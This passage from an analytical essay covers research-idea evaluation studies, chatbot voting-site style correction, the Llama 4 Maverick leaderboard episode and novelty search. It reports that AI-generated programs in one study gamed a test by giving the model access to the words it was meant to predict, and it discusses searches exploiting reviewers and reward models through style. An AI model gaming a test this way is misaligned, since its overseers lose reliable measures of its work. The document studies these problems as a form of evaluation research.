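| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

Careless work does not seem to explain why the model's ideas scored lower after they were carried out. The reviewers found both groups of papers about equally faithful to the original proposals and gave the code the same average grade. Participants spent fewer hours on the model's ideas (an average of 94, against 113 for the experts' ideas), but they knew those topics slightly better. Newer publications cannot explain the drop in novelty scores either. The second panel could compare the ideas with more recent papers, but this applied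 equally to the experts' ideas, whose novelty scores hardly changed.

### Why the fall is significant and the final difference is not

After the ideas were carried out, the model's scored below the experts' on all four measures, but with only 43 ideas in total, none of these differences was statistically significant (p between 0.18 and 0.59). The changes from the earlier scores did differ significantly on all four (p between 0.001 and 0.025). Si and colleagues explain that ideas vary greatly in quality, and that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes this variation.

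This explanation works only if ideas' early and late scores are strongly enough correlated. If both scores have a standard deviation of s and their correlation is r, the change between them has a standard deviation of s·√(2(1 − r)), which is smaller than s only when r is above 0.5. The study's correlations range from −0.32 to 0.21, so subtracting the early score must have added noise.

The changes are significant because they differ more between the two groups than the final scores do. The model's ideas scored higher than the experts' before they were carried out and lower afterward, so the difference between the groups' changes is the initial lead plus the final deficit. For effectiveness, this is 1.17 + 0.66 = 1.83, which is 2.8 times the final difference and only about 1.4 times as noisy. The result is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas relative to the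 experts', but weak evidence that the model's ideas were worse. Counting all 181 reviews as independent does make most of the final differences significant, but four or five reviews of the same paper provide little information about the model's other ideas.

Luck may also explain part of the fall in effectiveness. Across all the ideas in the first study, the model's ideas scored less than half a point higher than the experts' on expected effectiveness, whether the model or Si had selected them. Among the ideas that participants happened to carry out, the lead was 1.17 points, and unusually high early scores tend to fall when someone judges the ideas again. The novelty result doesn't have this problem, because the model's early lead was 0.87 among the executed ideas and between 0.76 and 0.92 among all the ideas.

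The early scores of individual ideas barely predicted their late scores. For the model's ideas, the correlation between the two was −0.02 for novelty, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.09 overall. It was −0.32 for excitement, though with 24 ideas this could easily be chance. For the experts' ideas, no correlation was above 0.21. But the reviewers' errors about the experts' ideas mostly cancelled out, since the average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness stayed the same. Their errors about the model's ideas were mostly in one direction, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would not have corrected that bias.

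Better agreement among reviewers would not necessarily have helped either, because reviewers who all overrate the same kind of proposal will agree with one another. Anthropic built TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, by looking for cases where people agree, and it estimates that researchers agree with the benchmark's verdicts 77% of the time. Those verdicts record which proposals experts prefer, not how the research turned out.

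### Faults that appear only in the results

The first reviewers, who saw only the proposals, often had to assume that a method would work. One wrote that a plan to reduce bias would make a solid paper, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Almost all reviewers who saw results discussed how well the method performed. They found that an elaborate technique for empathetic answers was not much better than a basic prompt asking for empathy, and that a method for trimming irrelevant context required a lot of computation. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier work, unsuitable measurements and results that might not hold elsewhere. The first reviewers had given these problems little attention.

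Some proposals appealed to reviewers partly because they included plans that were too expensive to carry out. One, about adapting answers to different cultures, called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate the outputs, and an early reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The participant who carried it out used a language model as the rater instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Participants made this substitution in six of the model's ideas and none of the experts'. Another of the model's proposals relied on a dataset that did not exist. Such impractical plans explain only a small part of the fall in the model's scores, however. When Si and colleagues left out the six ideas, the model's scores still fell significantly more than the experts'.

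### Whether a search exploited the reviewers

The fall in scores shows a weakness in the reviewers' judgment, but it doesn't show that a search exploited that weakness. The reviewers' scores played no part in generating or ranking the ideas. Si and colleagues did tailor the ranking to reviewers in general, by choosing the model that was best at telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones, which it did correctly 71.4% of the time. But that model agreed with the study's own reviewers only 53.3% of the time, barely better than chance, so using it to pick the top few of 200 ideas cannot have done much to favor what these reviewers liked. Most of the ideas' appeal probably came from how the model writes proposals, not from the ranking.

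In the two studies, reviewers overrated the novelty of the model's ideas by about one point more than that of the experts' ideas, even though the program had not learned from their ratings. A search that did learn from such ratings could exploit this error.

Developers who want cheaper ratings often use a language model as the evaluator, which may make matters worse. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports that language models preferred research questions written by models to those from real papers, whereas human experts preferred the questions from real papers far more often. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of the same ideas. In 10 of 26 pairs, a judge who read only the final text rated the untested rewrite higher, and access to the literature did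 not prevent this.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) used later papers to score research ideas without carrying them out. A program with access only to papers from before June 2023 generated 100 ideas, and Jiang searched 27,589 papers from the next 30 months for similar ones. Each idea got a score based on the citations and publication venue of its most successful match, or zero if it had none. Ideas that a language model had judged more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). A search steered by that model's novelty ratings would have tended to move away from the ideas that researchers went on to pursue.

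The method itself produces part of this correlation, since an idea that nobody else had scores zero, however good it is. Jiang acknowledges that this may undervalue revolutionary ideas. The language model that generated the ideas was also trained on texts up to December 2023, which may have included some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate.

### What newer models do

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, and its successors can carry out experiments themselves. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 proposed changes to two training programs, wrote the code and ran it. A search then built new ideas on those that had worked. Within ten rounds, the search raised a small model's accuracy on math problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course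 with the same assignment. It also cut another small model's training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

Reviewers' impressions did not influence these scores, but a search can exploit a test just as it can exploit a person. During early development, several generated programs changed the model to give it access to the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers had to rewrite the test to prevent this.

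*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the choice of experiments from the programming. In its eight machine-learning problems, the model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude, and a fixed coding agent does the rest. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempt with less than half the computing (a 2.3-fold advantage, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

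They also used another language model, which could search the literature, to sort 540 of the models' final solutions by originality. Many solutions only tuned a known recipe, others combined known parts, and some altered a part. None contained a new component, and neither did some 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The experts' solutions contained no new components either, so this is not a clear gap between models and people. Of the experts' solutions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% altered a part. The problems evidently rewarded skillful use of existing methods.

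The models' skill also depended on a trustworthy score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the compute efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The benchmark also supplies the problems, so it does not test whether a model can choose one worth solving. Experts did not rate the ideas before the experiments in either of these newer studies, so we don't know whether they would still overrate proposals from current models.

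### Ideas that look alike only side by side

A model's ideas can have a fault that even a perfect reviewer would miss when judging proposals one at a time. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works behind each one. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified each idea by why it was worth pursuing and what kind of method it proposed.

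| | Human papers | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reason: separate lines of research need connecting | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method: combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

Human papers more often replaced one faulty component or separated two mechanisms that earlier work had mixed up. Given the same earlier works, two models from different companies produced ideas more similar to each other's than to the human idea. Models proposed connecting separate lines of research more often when they reasoned at length before answering. With one small model, Qwen3-8B, the share of such ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1%.

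Each of these proposals looks like a sensible plan to connect two fields, and a reviewer would have to read twenty of them to notice that about half have the same plan. The ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were clustered too, even though they were slightly more specific than the human papers and contained less generic wording. Carrying out the ideas one by one would not reveal the pattern, because each combination that worked would count as a success. It also would not expose a copied idea that passes as new, because a copied method works as well as the original.

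The comparison somewhat favors people. The human ideas had survived experiments, revision and peer review, whereas the models had one attempt. Li and Chen note that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between finished work and first drafts. But that difference doesn't explain the extra similarity between models, because all of them were writing first drafts.

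### The price of carrying ideas out

The participants in the execution study earned $20 an hour, plus $600 for finishing. Their work on the 43 projects cost about $114,000 and the reviews another $9,000, or about $2,850 per idea, not counting computing. Reviews of a written proposal had cost about $57 per idea, one fiftieth as much. Carrying out the 200 or so distinct ideas that the program had found on a single topic would have cost about $570,000 and taken about 20,000 hours of work.

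Carrying out only the best-rated proposals could save money, depending on how well ratings predict results. If early ratings have a correlation of r with later ones, the best-rated of 100 proposals will on average end up 2.51·r standard deviations above the mean. The study found a correlation of 0.17 for the effectiveness of the model's ideas, which gives 0.43 standard deviations. Reviewing 100 proposals costs about as much as carrying out two at random and keeping the better one, which gives 0.56. Reviewing is therefore better only if r is above about 0.22. The study's estimate is based on 24 ideas, so the true correlation could easily be above or below that.

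Automation is lowering these costs. In TasteVal, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. This makes it practical to test many more ideas, but only where an experiment consists of running a program and gives a quick, clear result. Simulating the outcome could be cheaper still, but would be least reliable for the most unusual ideas. *IdeaScientist* (2026) observes that results reflect the skill of whoever carries out an idea as well as the idea itself. Si and colleagues also caution that improvements in small experiments may disappear at a larger scale.

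Learning from real results can also make a search less varied. In the same 2026 study, the researchers trained a smaller model to propose ideas, using experimental results as the reward. The average result improved, but the best result in each round did not. On one of the two tasks, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start of training and 119 by the end. Ideas that the system failed to implement earned zero, the same as worthless ones. The ideas that the model had thought about longest failed most often, so it learned to think less and propose safe ideas rather than difficult ones.

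Scores given after people carry out ideas can similarly miss some of the ideas' value. The Stanford researchers did not allow changes to the proposed method, because otherwise the scores would have reflected the participants' ideas as well as the original ones. But most research depends on such changes. Li and Chen traced eight projects in detail, and in each one a particular result or paper led to the decisive revision of the idea. A proposal that fails as written can still be a stepping stone, and a score given after three months does not account for what someone else might later make of it. A search can reduce this loss by keeping failed ideas and their results in its archive, the stored collection of candidates that it can build on. The Stanford researchers let participants keep the projects they had carried out, and several later turned theirs into paper submissions.

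## Removing the effect of length and formatting: chatbot voting sites

A website that collects votes on chatbot answers can limit the influence of surface features such as length, formatting and polish. This is cheaper than paying someone to try out the advice in each answer, which a site with more than a hundred thousand votes can't do. The site can hide such a feature from voters, have a program rewrite all the answers in one style, or let people vote on the originals and correct the scores afterwards.

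Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, hides the models' names until a visitor has voted. Some visitors get around this by asking a model its name. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has used a language model since July 2025 to find such conversations and discards the votes from them, which make up less than 4% of the total. Length and formatting are harder to hide, since every answer has some length and a table may be unreadable as plain text. LMArena leaves both visible and corrects the scores for their effect.

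### How style control works

The site ranks chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning wins and losses into ratings. Each chatbot has a strength β, and the probability that A beats B in a vote is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. They measure how often people prefer a chatbot, whatever the reason. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, explains in *Does style matter?* (2024) how it added a term for surface features:

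P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ·z)).

Here z is the difference between the two answers in some feature, and γ is that feature's weight, which the program estimates together with the strengths. For length, z is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled so that its standard deviation is 1. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra tokens count much less between two answers of about 500 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. The site used four such terms, for length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

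Suppose A is slightly better than B, with β_A − β_B = 0.10, but writes 200 tokens where B writes 400. The relative difference in length is −200/600, or −1/3. If one standard deviation is 1/3, z is −1. LMSYS estimated γ for length at 0.249, so the exponent contains 0.10 − 0.249 = −0.149, and A wins with a probability of 46.3%. With answers of equal length, it would win 52.5% of the time. If every vote between the two were like this one, the plain formula would put B ahead by 0.149, or 26 points on the site's scale, where 400 points mean tenfold odds, while the corrected formula would put A ahead by 17 points.

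The program can separate strength from length only because lengths vary from vote to vote. If A's answers were always half as long as B's, we could not tell from votes between them whether people disliked A or disliked short answers. The estimate of γ therefore comes mostly from votes in which an answer was longer or shorter than usual for that pair of chatbots. The correction applies this estimate to consistent differences in length between chatbots, which may not affect votes in the same way. For example, a refusal is short and plain, and it loses because it doesn't help, but the formula attributes part of that loss to its length.

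In LMSYS's data, length mattered far more than formatting. Its weight of 0.249 means one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 28% higher odds of winning, compared with 2 to 3% for each of the other features. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, since long answers tend to contain more lists. After LMSYS corrected for all four features, the top model stayed first, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

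Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes similar preferences on a second voting site, a chat service that occasionally asks its users to compare two answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Unexpectedly, users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a wait with more thorough work, and it corrects for loading time as well.

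That correction may remove something of value. Some chatbots take longer to answer because they reason at length first, and Scale AI found that this reasoning helped on difficult questions. Correcting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd place to 7th in its reasoning version, but only to 4th in its ordinary version. Correcting for formatting is easier to justify, because how a site displays an answer has little to do with how well the chatbot reasoned. OpenAI's o3 often sent its answers without the codes that produce headings and bold type, and it rose from 9th place to 5th when Scale AI corrected for this.

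The weights also differ between uses. In August 2025, LMArena noticed that style had different effects in web search answers than in ordinary chat, and it went back to the plain formula for its search ranking while it studied why.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced its language model Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that he at first assumed the released model had earned this rank, then noticed that the announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version".

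LMArena published more than 2,000 of this version's comparisons. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human preferences. LMArena then tested the version that people could download.

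| Version of Llama 4 Maverick | Rank on LMArena |
|---|---|
| Tuned for chat, ordinary ranking | 2nd |
| Tuned for chat, with style control | 5th |
| Released to the public | 32nd |

If style control had removed everything the tuning added, the tuned version would have ranked near the released one, but it fell only three places. The correction covered only length and three kinds of formatting, and the tuned answers differed from ordinary ones in other ways too. Some of the remaining gap may reflect better answers, since tuning a model for conversation can also make its answers more useful. The ranks also exaggerate the gap because, according to The Decoder, many models' scores differ only slightly.

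Later that month, LMArena staff extended the correction to emoji and tone, using a language model to sort answers from very negative to very positive. Chen, Chiang and colleagues report in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that the experimental Maverick dropped in rank when they corrected for these features along with length and formatting. Emoji had almost no effect of their own. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The researchers think the second result reflects requests such as "Roast me", which call for a rude answer. A formula with a single weight for rudeness can't distinguish these answers from those of a chatbot that is rude to everyone.

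The site extended its correction only after a heavily tuned model had exposed a gap in it. A search that produces many variants can find appealing features that a correction doesn't yet cover, even if no one has identified those features beforehand.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private models that Meta tested on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. The site let some companies test models anonymously and publish only the scores they liked. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same site, but the team supported its argument with simulations and its own test submissions.

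Choosing the best of many variants inflates a score in two ways. Even if 27 variants were equally good, luck would put the highest score among them about two standard errors above the true level on average. New votes would correct this error. If the variants differ in how well they please voters, choosing the highest score tends to select the most pleasing one, which would keep its lead in new votes. Since September 2025, when LMArena has tested a model anonymously, it has marked the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. This deals with luck, and with companies that release a different model from the one they tested, but not with a model that really pleases voters through its style.

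Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time. They also found that increasing the share of the site's data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a test with similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. A limit on variants would slow a search that uses voters as its evaluators, but a company could still train on old votes and search privately against a model that predicts new ones.

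### What 137,293 French votes show

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 votes in which people picked a winner on Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. Zilinskas works for the site. For each vote, the team measured only the text the voter had seen by then, and it estimated the effects of the text's features together with the strengths of 116 models.

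| One standard deviation more of | Odds of winning, feature alone | With other formatting included | With length and language included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because the features occur together. An answer with a lot of bold text is usually also long and has headers, so an estimate for one feature alone includes effects of the others. The last column uses slightly fewer votes because some language measures were missing, but this makes little difference. On the same votes, the estimate for bold still fell from 20.4% to 11.0%.

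Between two equally strong models, 19% higher odds of winning raise a model's share of votes from 50% to 54.3%, and 11% higher odds raise it to 52.6%. The advantage is small in a single comparison, but a company can easily apply bold type to every answer. On the usual rating scale, the two increases in odds are worth about 30 and 18 points.

Length added 8.3% to the odds, less than bold text did, whereas LMSYS had found length to be far more important than formatting. The two results are not directly comparable, because LMSYS measured relative differences and the French team measured absolute ones. Varied vocabulary had a larger association than length or bold text, at 16.8%, which may partly reflect technical terms that a good answer needs.

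A single weight for length is also too simple. When the French team divided the votes by answer length, a standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among the shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among the longer ones. A correction with one average weight therefore deducts too little from a chatbot that expands very short answers and too much from one that expands long ones. A search that kept moving toward longer answers would eventually produce answers longer than any used to estimate the weight.

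Correcting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. On the live site, which corrects for length and formatting by default, turning the correction on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. An existing belief that GPT-5.3 is the stronger model is not independent evidence for the corrected ranking, though it will make that ranking seem more plausible.

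Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven tests of capability that don't depend on votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and covered 38 of the models. Its correlation with the uncorrected ranking was 0.717, which fell to 0.703 after correcting for formatting and to 0.635 after the full correction. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the corresponding correlations were 0.753, 0.741 and 0.664. The formatting correction lowered agreement with all seven tests and the full correction with six of them, but all of these changes could have been due to chance.

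So the outside tests gave no sign that the corrected ranking measures capability better, though they don't show that it is worse either. Neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium was among the 38 models in the index, so the comparison missed the largest changes. Capability tests also mostly check final answers in science, mathematics and programming, and don't measure how clearly a model explains its answer, which voters may rightly care about.

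### Bias, or part of a better answer

Formatting may sway voters who would otherwise choose differently, in which case correcting for it removes a bias. It may also help people find and understand what they need, and then the correction penalizes good answers. Votes alone can't distinguish these cases. Suppose the appeal a in the earlier score q + a comes entirely from one measured feature, such as bold text, whose correlation with quality is ρ. How strongly the feature predicts the score depends on ρ + σ, where σ is again the spread of appeal. This sum may be large because bold text misleads people or because good answers use more of it.

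The correction subtracts everything the feature predicts, including the part of quality it predicts. The winner of 100 candidates then has an expected quality of 2.51·√(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation of feature with quality (ρ) | Spread of appeal (σ) | Winner's quality, uncorrected | Winner's quality, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.24 | 2.51 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.12 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.37 | 2.17 |
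| 0.5 | 1 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.90 | 2.17 |

If the feature is unrelated to quality, the correction works perfectly. Otherwise, it helps only when σ is greater than ρ/(1 − 2ρ²). At ρ = 0.5, this means it does harm unless appeal varies more than quality, and once ρ exceeds about 0.71 it never helps. The French result showed no clear gain or loss in agreement with outside tests, as one would expect near the break-even point, but a moderate effect in either direction could also go undetected in seven small comparisons.

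Some of the French data suggest that voters reward formatting for good reasons. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds in programming tasks and 6.1% lower odds in writing tasks, so voters seem to like them where they suit the task. Zilinskas and colleagues also cite a review of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped learners remember and apply what they had read. However, the person who adds emphasis to teaching material usually knows which points matter, while a chatbot can put a false claim in bold.

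Other data fit the view that people rely on formatting when they lack better evidence. In an analysis of formatting alone, bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single question, but only 7.4% higher odds when they voted after a longer conversation, where they had also seen how each chatbot handled corrections and follow-up questions. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may ask different questions or read differently.

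An experiment could resolve much of this. A site could show the same answer with formatting to some visitors and without it to others, and record how often each version wins. If the formatted version won more often, the site could ask visitors factual questions about the answer to find out whether formatting had helped them understand it or had only impressed them. LMSYS said in 2024 that it was looking forward to running randomized trials of this kind, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them in September 2026. Until someone runs them, their advice to publish both rankings side by side seems right, since a large gap at least shows that a model's position depends on how its answers look.

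The choice between scores matters more in a search, because a search has to keep some candidates and discard others. One reasonable approach is to keep the candidates that do well under both scores and examine those whose rank changes most.

### Who wrote it shows in more than the length

Some researchers avoid the statistics by comparing only texts of about the same length. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Style over Substance*. They studied votes in which people watched a short video, read two descriptions of the emotions in it, and chose the more accurate one. Seven programs wrote the descriptions, and each pair came from two different programs. Developers use such votes to train models that predict which description people will prefer.

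The team built a predictor that used only the lengths of the two descriptions and which programs had written them. On 1,625 pairs it scored 65.8, on a scale where guessing gives about 50. A model given both descriptions, frames of the video and the audio scored 66.8.

They then kept only the 310 pairs whose lengths differed by less than 15%.

| Predictor | All pairs | Pairs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
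| Lengths only | 56.1 | 40.0 |
| Lengths and writers | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Model that read the texts | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| Model with texts, video frames and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 |

Matching the lengths made length useless for prediction, but knowing who wrote each text still predicted almost as well as reading the descriptions and watching the video. The models weren't told who the writer was, but they could have inferred this from the wording, since a simple program that counted words and pairs of words identified the writer 99.5% of the time.

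The programs' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and some programs may simply describe emotions better. If so, picking the usual winner is a sensible guess. But the trained models also picked the usual winner in 63 to 80% of the 552 pairs where people preferred the description by the program that usually did worse. A search that used such a model as its evaluator could raise its score by imitating the most popular program's phrasing, whether or not the description fit the video.

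Yang and colleagues also trained a model to give scores uncorrelated with length or the writer's record. Its accuracy fell to 50.5, about the level of guessing. Either the votes contained little else that the model could learn, or, as the team acknowledges is possible, the training removed information about real quality along with style.

### Putting research ideas into one style

Rewriting aims to change all such cues at once. In the Stanford study of research ideas, Si and colleagues first gave the human experts and the language model the same template, with fields for the title, the problem, the motivation, the proposed method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test examples and a fallback plan. This kept either side from gaining an advantage by including more detail. They then instructed a language model to rewrite every proposal in the same style and format without changing the content.

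They checked this step in two ways. In a small test, experts tried to tell the model's ideas from the human ones after rewriting and were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Chenglei Si also compared each human proposal with its rewritten version to make sure nothing was missing. This is more care than most studies take, but the comparison relied on the judgment of one person, who had also designed the experiment. Someone looking for missing content can easily overlook a change of emphasis, such as a cautious guess rewritten as a confident plan.

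The reviewers still found the model's rewritten ideas more novel, but that lead disappeared once people had carried the ideas out. At least part of what impressed the reviewers must therefore have been in the content, so changing the style could not remove it.

Rewriting a text also does less to hide which model wrote it from a computer than from a person. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program on 10,000 answers from each of four language models to recognize which one had written a text. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

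| Change to the answers | Writer correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 96.3% |
| One paragraph of at most 100 words | 93.0% |
| Plain text without formatting | 91.4% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 92.2% |
| Translated into Chinese | 92.7% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 57.5% |

Only the summary made the writers much harder to identify, and a summary leaves out content. Models evidently differ in what they mention as well as how they phrase it. The Stanford experts had no such training, so their 50% doesn't conflict with these figures. But a reward model that learns from thousands of verdicts is closer to the program of Sun and colleagues than to a human reader. Rewriting may protect human reviewers from style cues but leave enough of those cues for a reward model to learn.

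The common style also affects readers' preferences. In *LLM or Human?*, a 2026 experiment with research abstracts, 45% of readers preferred versions that a language model had edited, compared with 27 to 28% each for the human originals and for abstracts that the model had written from scratch. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) likewise found that readers tended to prefer a model's paraphrases of scientific texts for clarity and excitement, though many still favored the human version. If a model rewrites every candidate, they all benefit, but badly written proposals probably benefit more than polished ones. That is welcome if the writing is irrelevant, but if the confused writing reflected a confused idea, reviewers lose a useful warning.

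### When the form is the new thing

All three methods assume that a candidate's content can be separated from its presentation. This is mostly true of answers to factual questions. But in Guillaume Apollinaire's poem "Il pleut", the letters run down the page like rain, and converting it to plain text would leave a few lines of verse and remove what was new about it. For images on Picbreeder, the separation makes no sense, because an image has no content apart from its appearance.

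In science, a new form can be valuable even when it expresses nothing new. In the late 1940s, Richard Feynman began to draw diagrams for calculations about electrons and light. Freeman Dyson soon showed that Feynman's method was equivalent to the equations of Julian Schwinger and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga. A reviewer who received all three theories in one standard notation would have seen the same theory three times. Physicists adopted the diagrams because they made long calculations manageable, and the notation became a stepping stone to results that few people would have reached with the older methods.

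Hiding and rewriting would remove such a candidate's advantage before anyone could judge it. Statistical correction is gentler, because people still see the original. It deducts only the average effect of the features it measures, so an unusual layout that people like for its own sake keeps most of its lead. The risk is greater when the new form looks like padding. For example, a notation that takes more space but makes each step easy to check would get the same deduction as an equally long answer that repeats itself.

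A search for new things could show some evaluators each candidate's original version and others a rewritten version. Most candidates should score about the same in both. If one scores much lower after rewriting, it may have offered only polish, or its form may have been the discovery. Someone can find out which by trying to use it.

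## Forcing variety into what people choose from: three experiments

Correcting for length or formatting changes how a search counts people's verdicts. A search can instead change what people choose from, by ensuring that candidates differ from each other or from earlier ones. Three experiments, published between 2011 and 2024, tried this on robots in mazes, abstract images and pictures generated from text. None measured exploitation directly. They recorded how fast a search succeeded or how people rated its results, so we have to infer the effect on exploitation from how the methods work and from later studies. Their programs are long out of date, but researchers now apply the same ideas to language models.

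### A button for something new

The mazes come from earlier work by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. A small neural network steers a simulated robot, which senses nearby walls and the general direction of the goal and has 400 time steps to get there. Because the mazes contain dead ends close to the goal, the obvious way to evolve a good network, keeping the robots that finish closest, fills the search with robots that are stuck. It also discards robots that first move away from the goal, even though a robot has to do this to reach it.

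Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards a robot for finishing where few earlier robots have finished. It measures this by the sparseness of the area around the robot:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)].

Here x is the point where the robot finished, μ₁ to μ_k are the k nearest points where other robots finished, and dist is the distance between two points. The maze experiments used k = 15. With k = 3, for example, a robot whose nearest neighbors finished 10, 12 and 14 units away has a sparseness of 12, and one whose neighbors finished 0, 1 and 2 units away has a sparseness of 1. If the sparseness exceeds a threshold, the program adds the robot to a permanent archive, so later robots that finish in the same place score low. At first, robots that stand still, run in circles or get stuck in corners count as new. Once the archive covers the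 places that are easy to reach, only robots that get farther through the maze count as new.

Woolley and Stanley (2014) made novelty search an interactive tool in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*. A user saw the paths of 12 robots, selected the promising ones and chose one of three operations. "Step" produced direct offspring of the selected robots. "Novelty" ran a novelty search in the background, starting from the selected robots, until it found at least 12 that behaved differently from everything seen so far in the session. "Optimize" ran an ordinary search for robots that finished closer to the goal.

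Six users familiar with such algorithms solved each of two mazes five times. For comparison, five people solved each maze six times without the novelty option, and programs made 30 attempts at each maze with no human help.

| Method | Robots tested, medium maze | Robots tested, hard maze | User operations, hard maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the novelty option | 6,729 | 7,481 | 32 |
| People without it | 12,741 | 24,447 | 1,180 |
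| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 | – |
| Reward for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 | – |
| Reward for finishing close to the goal | 55,066 | 4 of 30 runs succeeded | – |

The novelty option reduced judging even more than computing. At 12 robots per screen, 32 operations require looking at about 380 robots, and 1,180 operations require looking at about 14,000. A run on the hard maze took less than seven minutes on average with the option, while people without it generally could not finish in one sitting. Those who had the option used "Novelty" mostly at the beginning and "Optimize" at the end, once they had a robot worth perfecting.

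The comparison between the two groups of people is weaker than these figures suggest. The average of 1,180 operations reflects some very long runs, since the standard deviation was 1,838. The groups also differed in more than the novelty option. In the group without it, each "Step" changed the network's connection strengths with eight times the mutation power (0.8 against 0.1), which makes fine adjustments harder. Woolley and Stanley report p-values below 10⁻⁵ for the hard maze, but their means and standard deviations give a value between 0.001 and 0.002 when people with the option are compared with people without it. Even that calculation treats the 30 runs in each group as independent, although only five or six people produced them. The evidence for an advantage over novelty search alone is stronger.

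The maze left little for a search to exploit, because a robot either reaches the goal or does not, and users could see its whole path. The experiment is still indirectly relevant to exploitation. Appeal accumulates over rounds of human choice, and 32 rounds give it fewer chances to build up than 1,180. But each choice may have a larger effect, since the robots on a novelty screen differ more than siblings do.

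The maze also made difference easy to define. A finishing point is two numbers within fixed limits, so a search eventually runs out of trivial ways to be new. Pictures and texts have no such limits, and Woolley and Stanley mention that novelty search can get lost in very large spaces. One remedy is to let the user set the limits. In *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (2025), the user marks a region of interest, which they can move at any time, and the program looks for as much variety as possible inside it. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) uses difference for another purpose. Its users rank three robot movements at a time, and the program picks new movements that should be easy to tell apart and better than the last ones.

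### One image in sixteen

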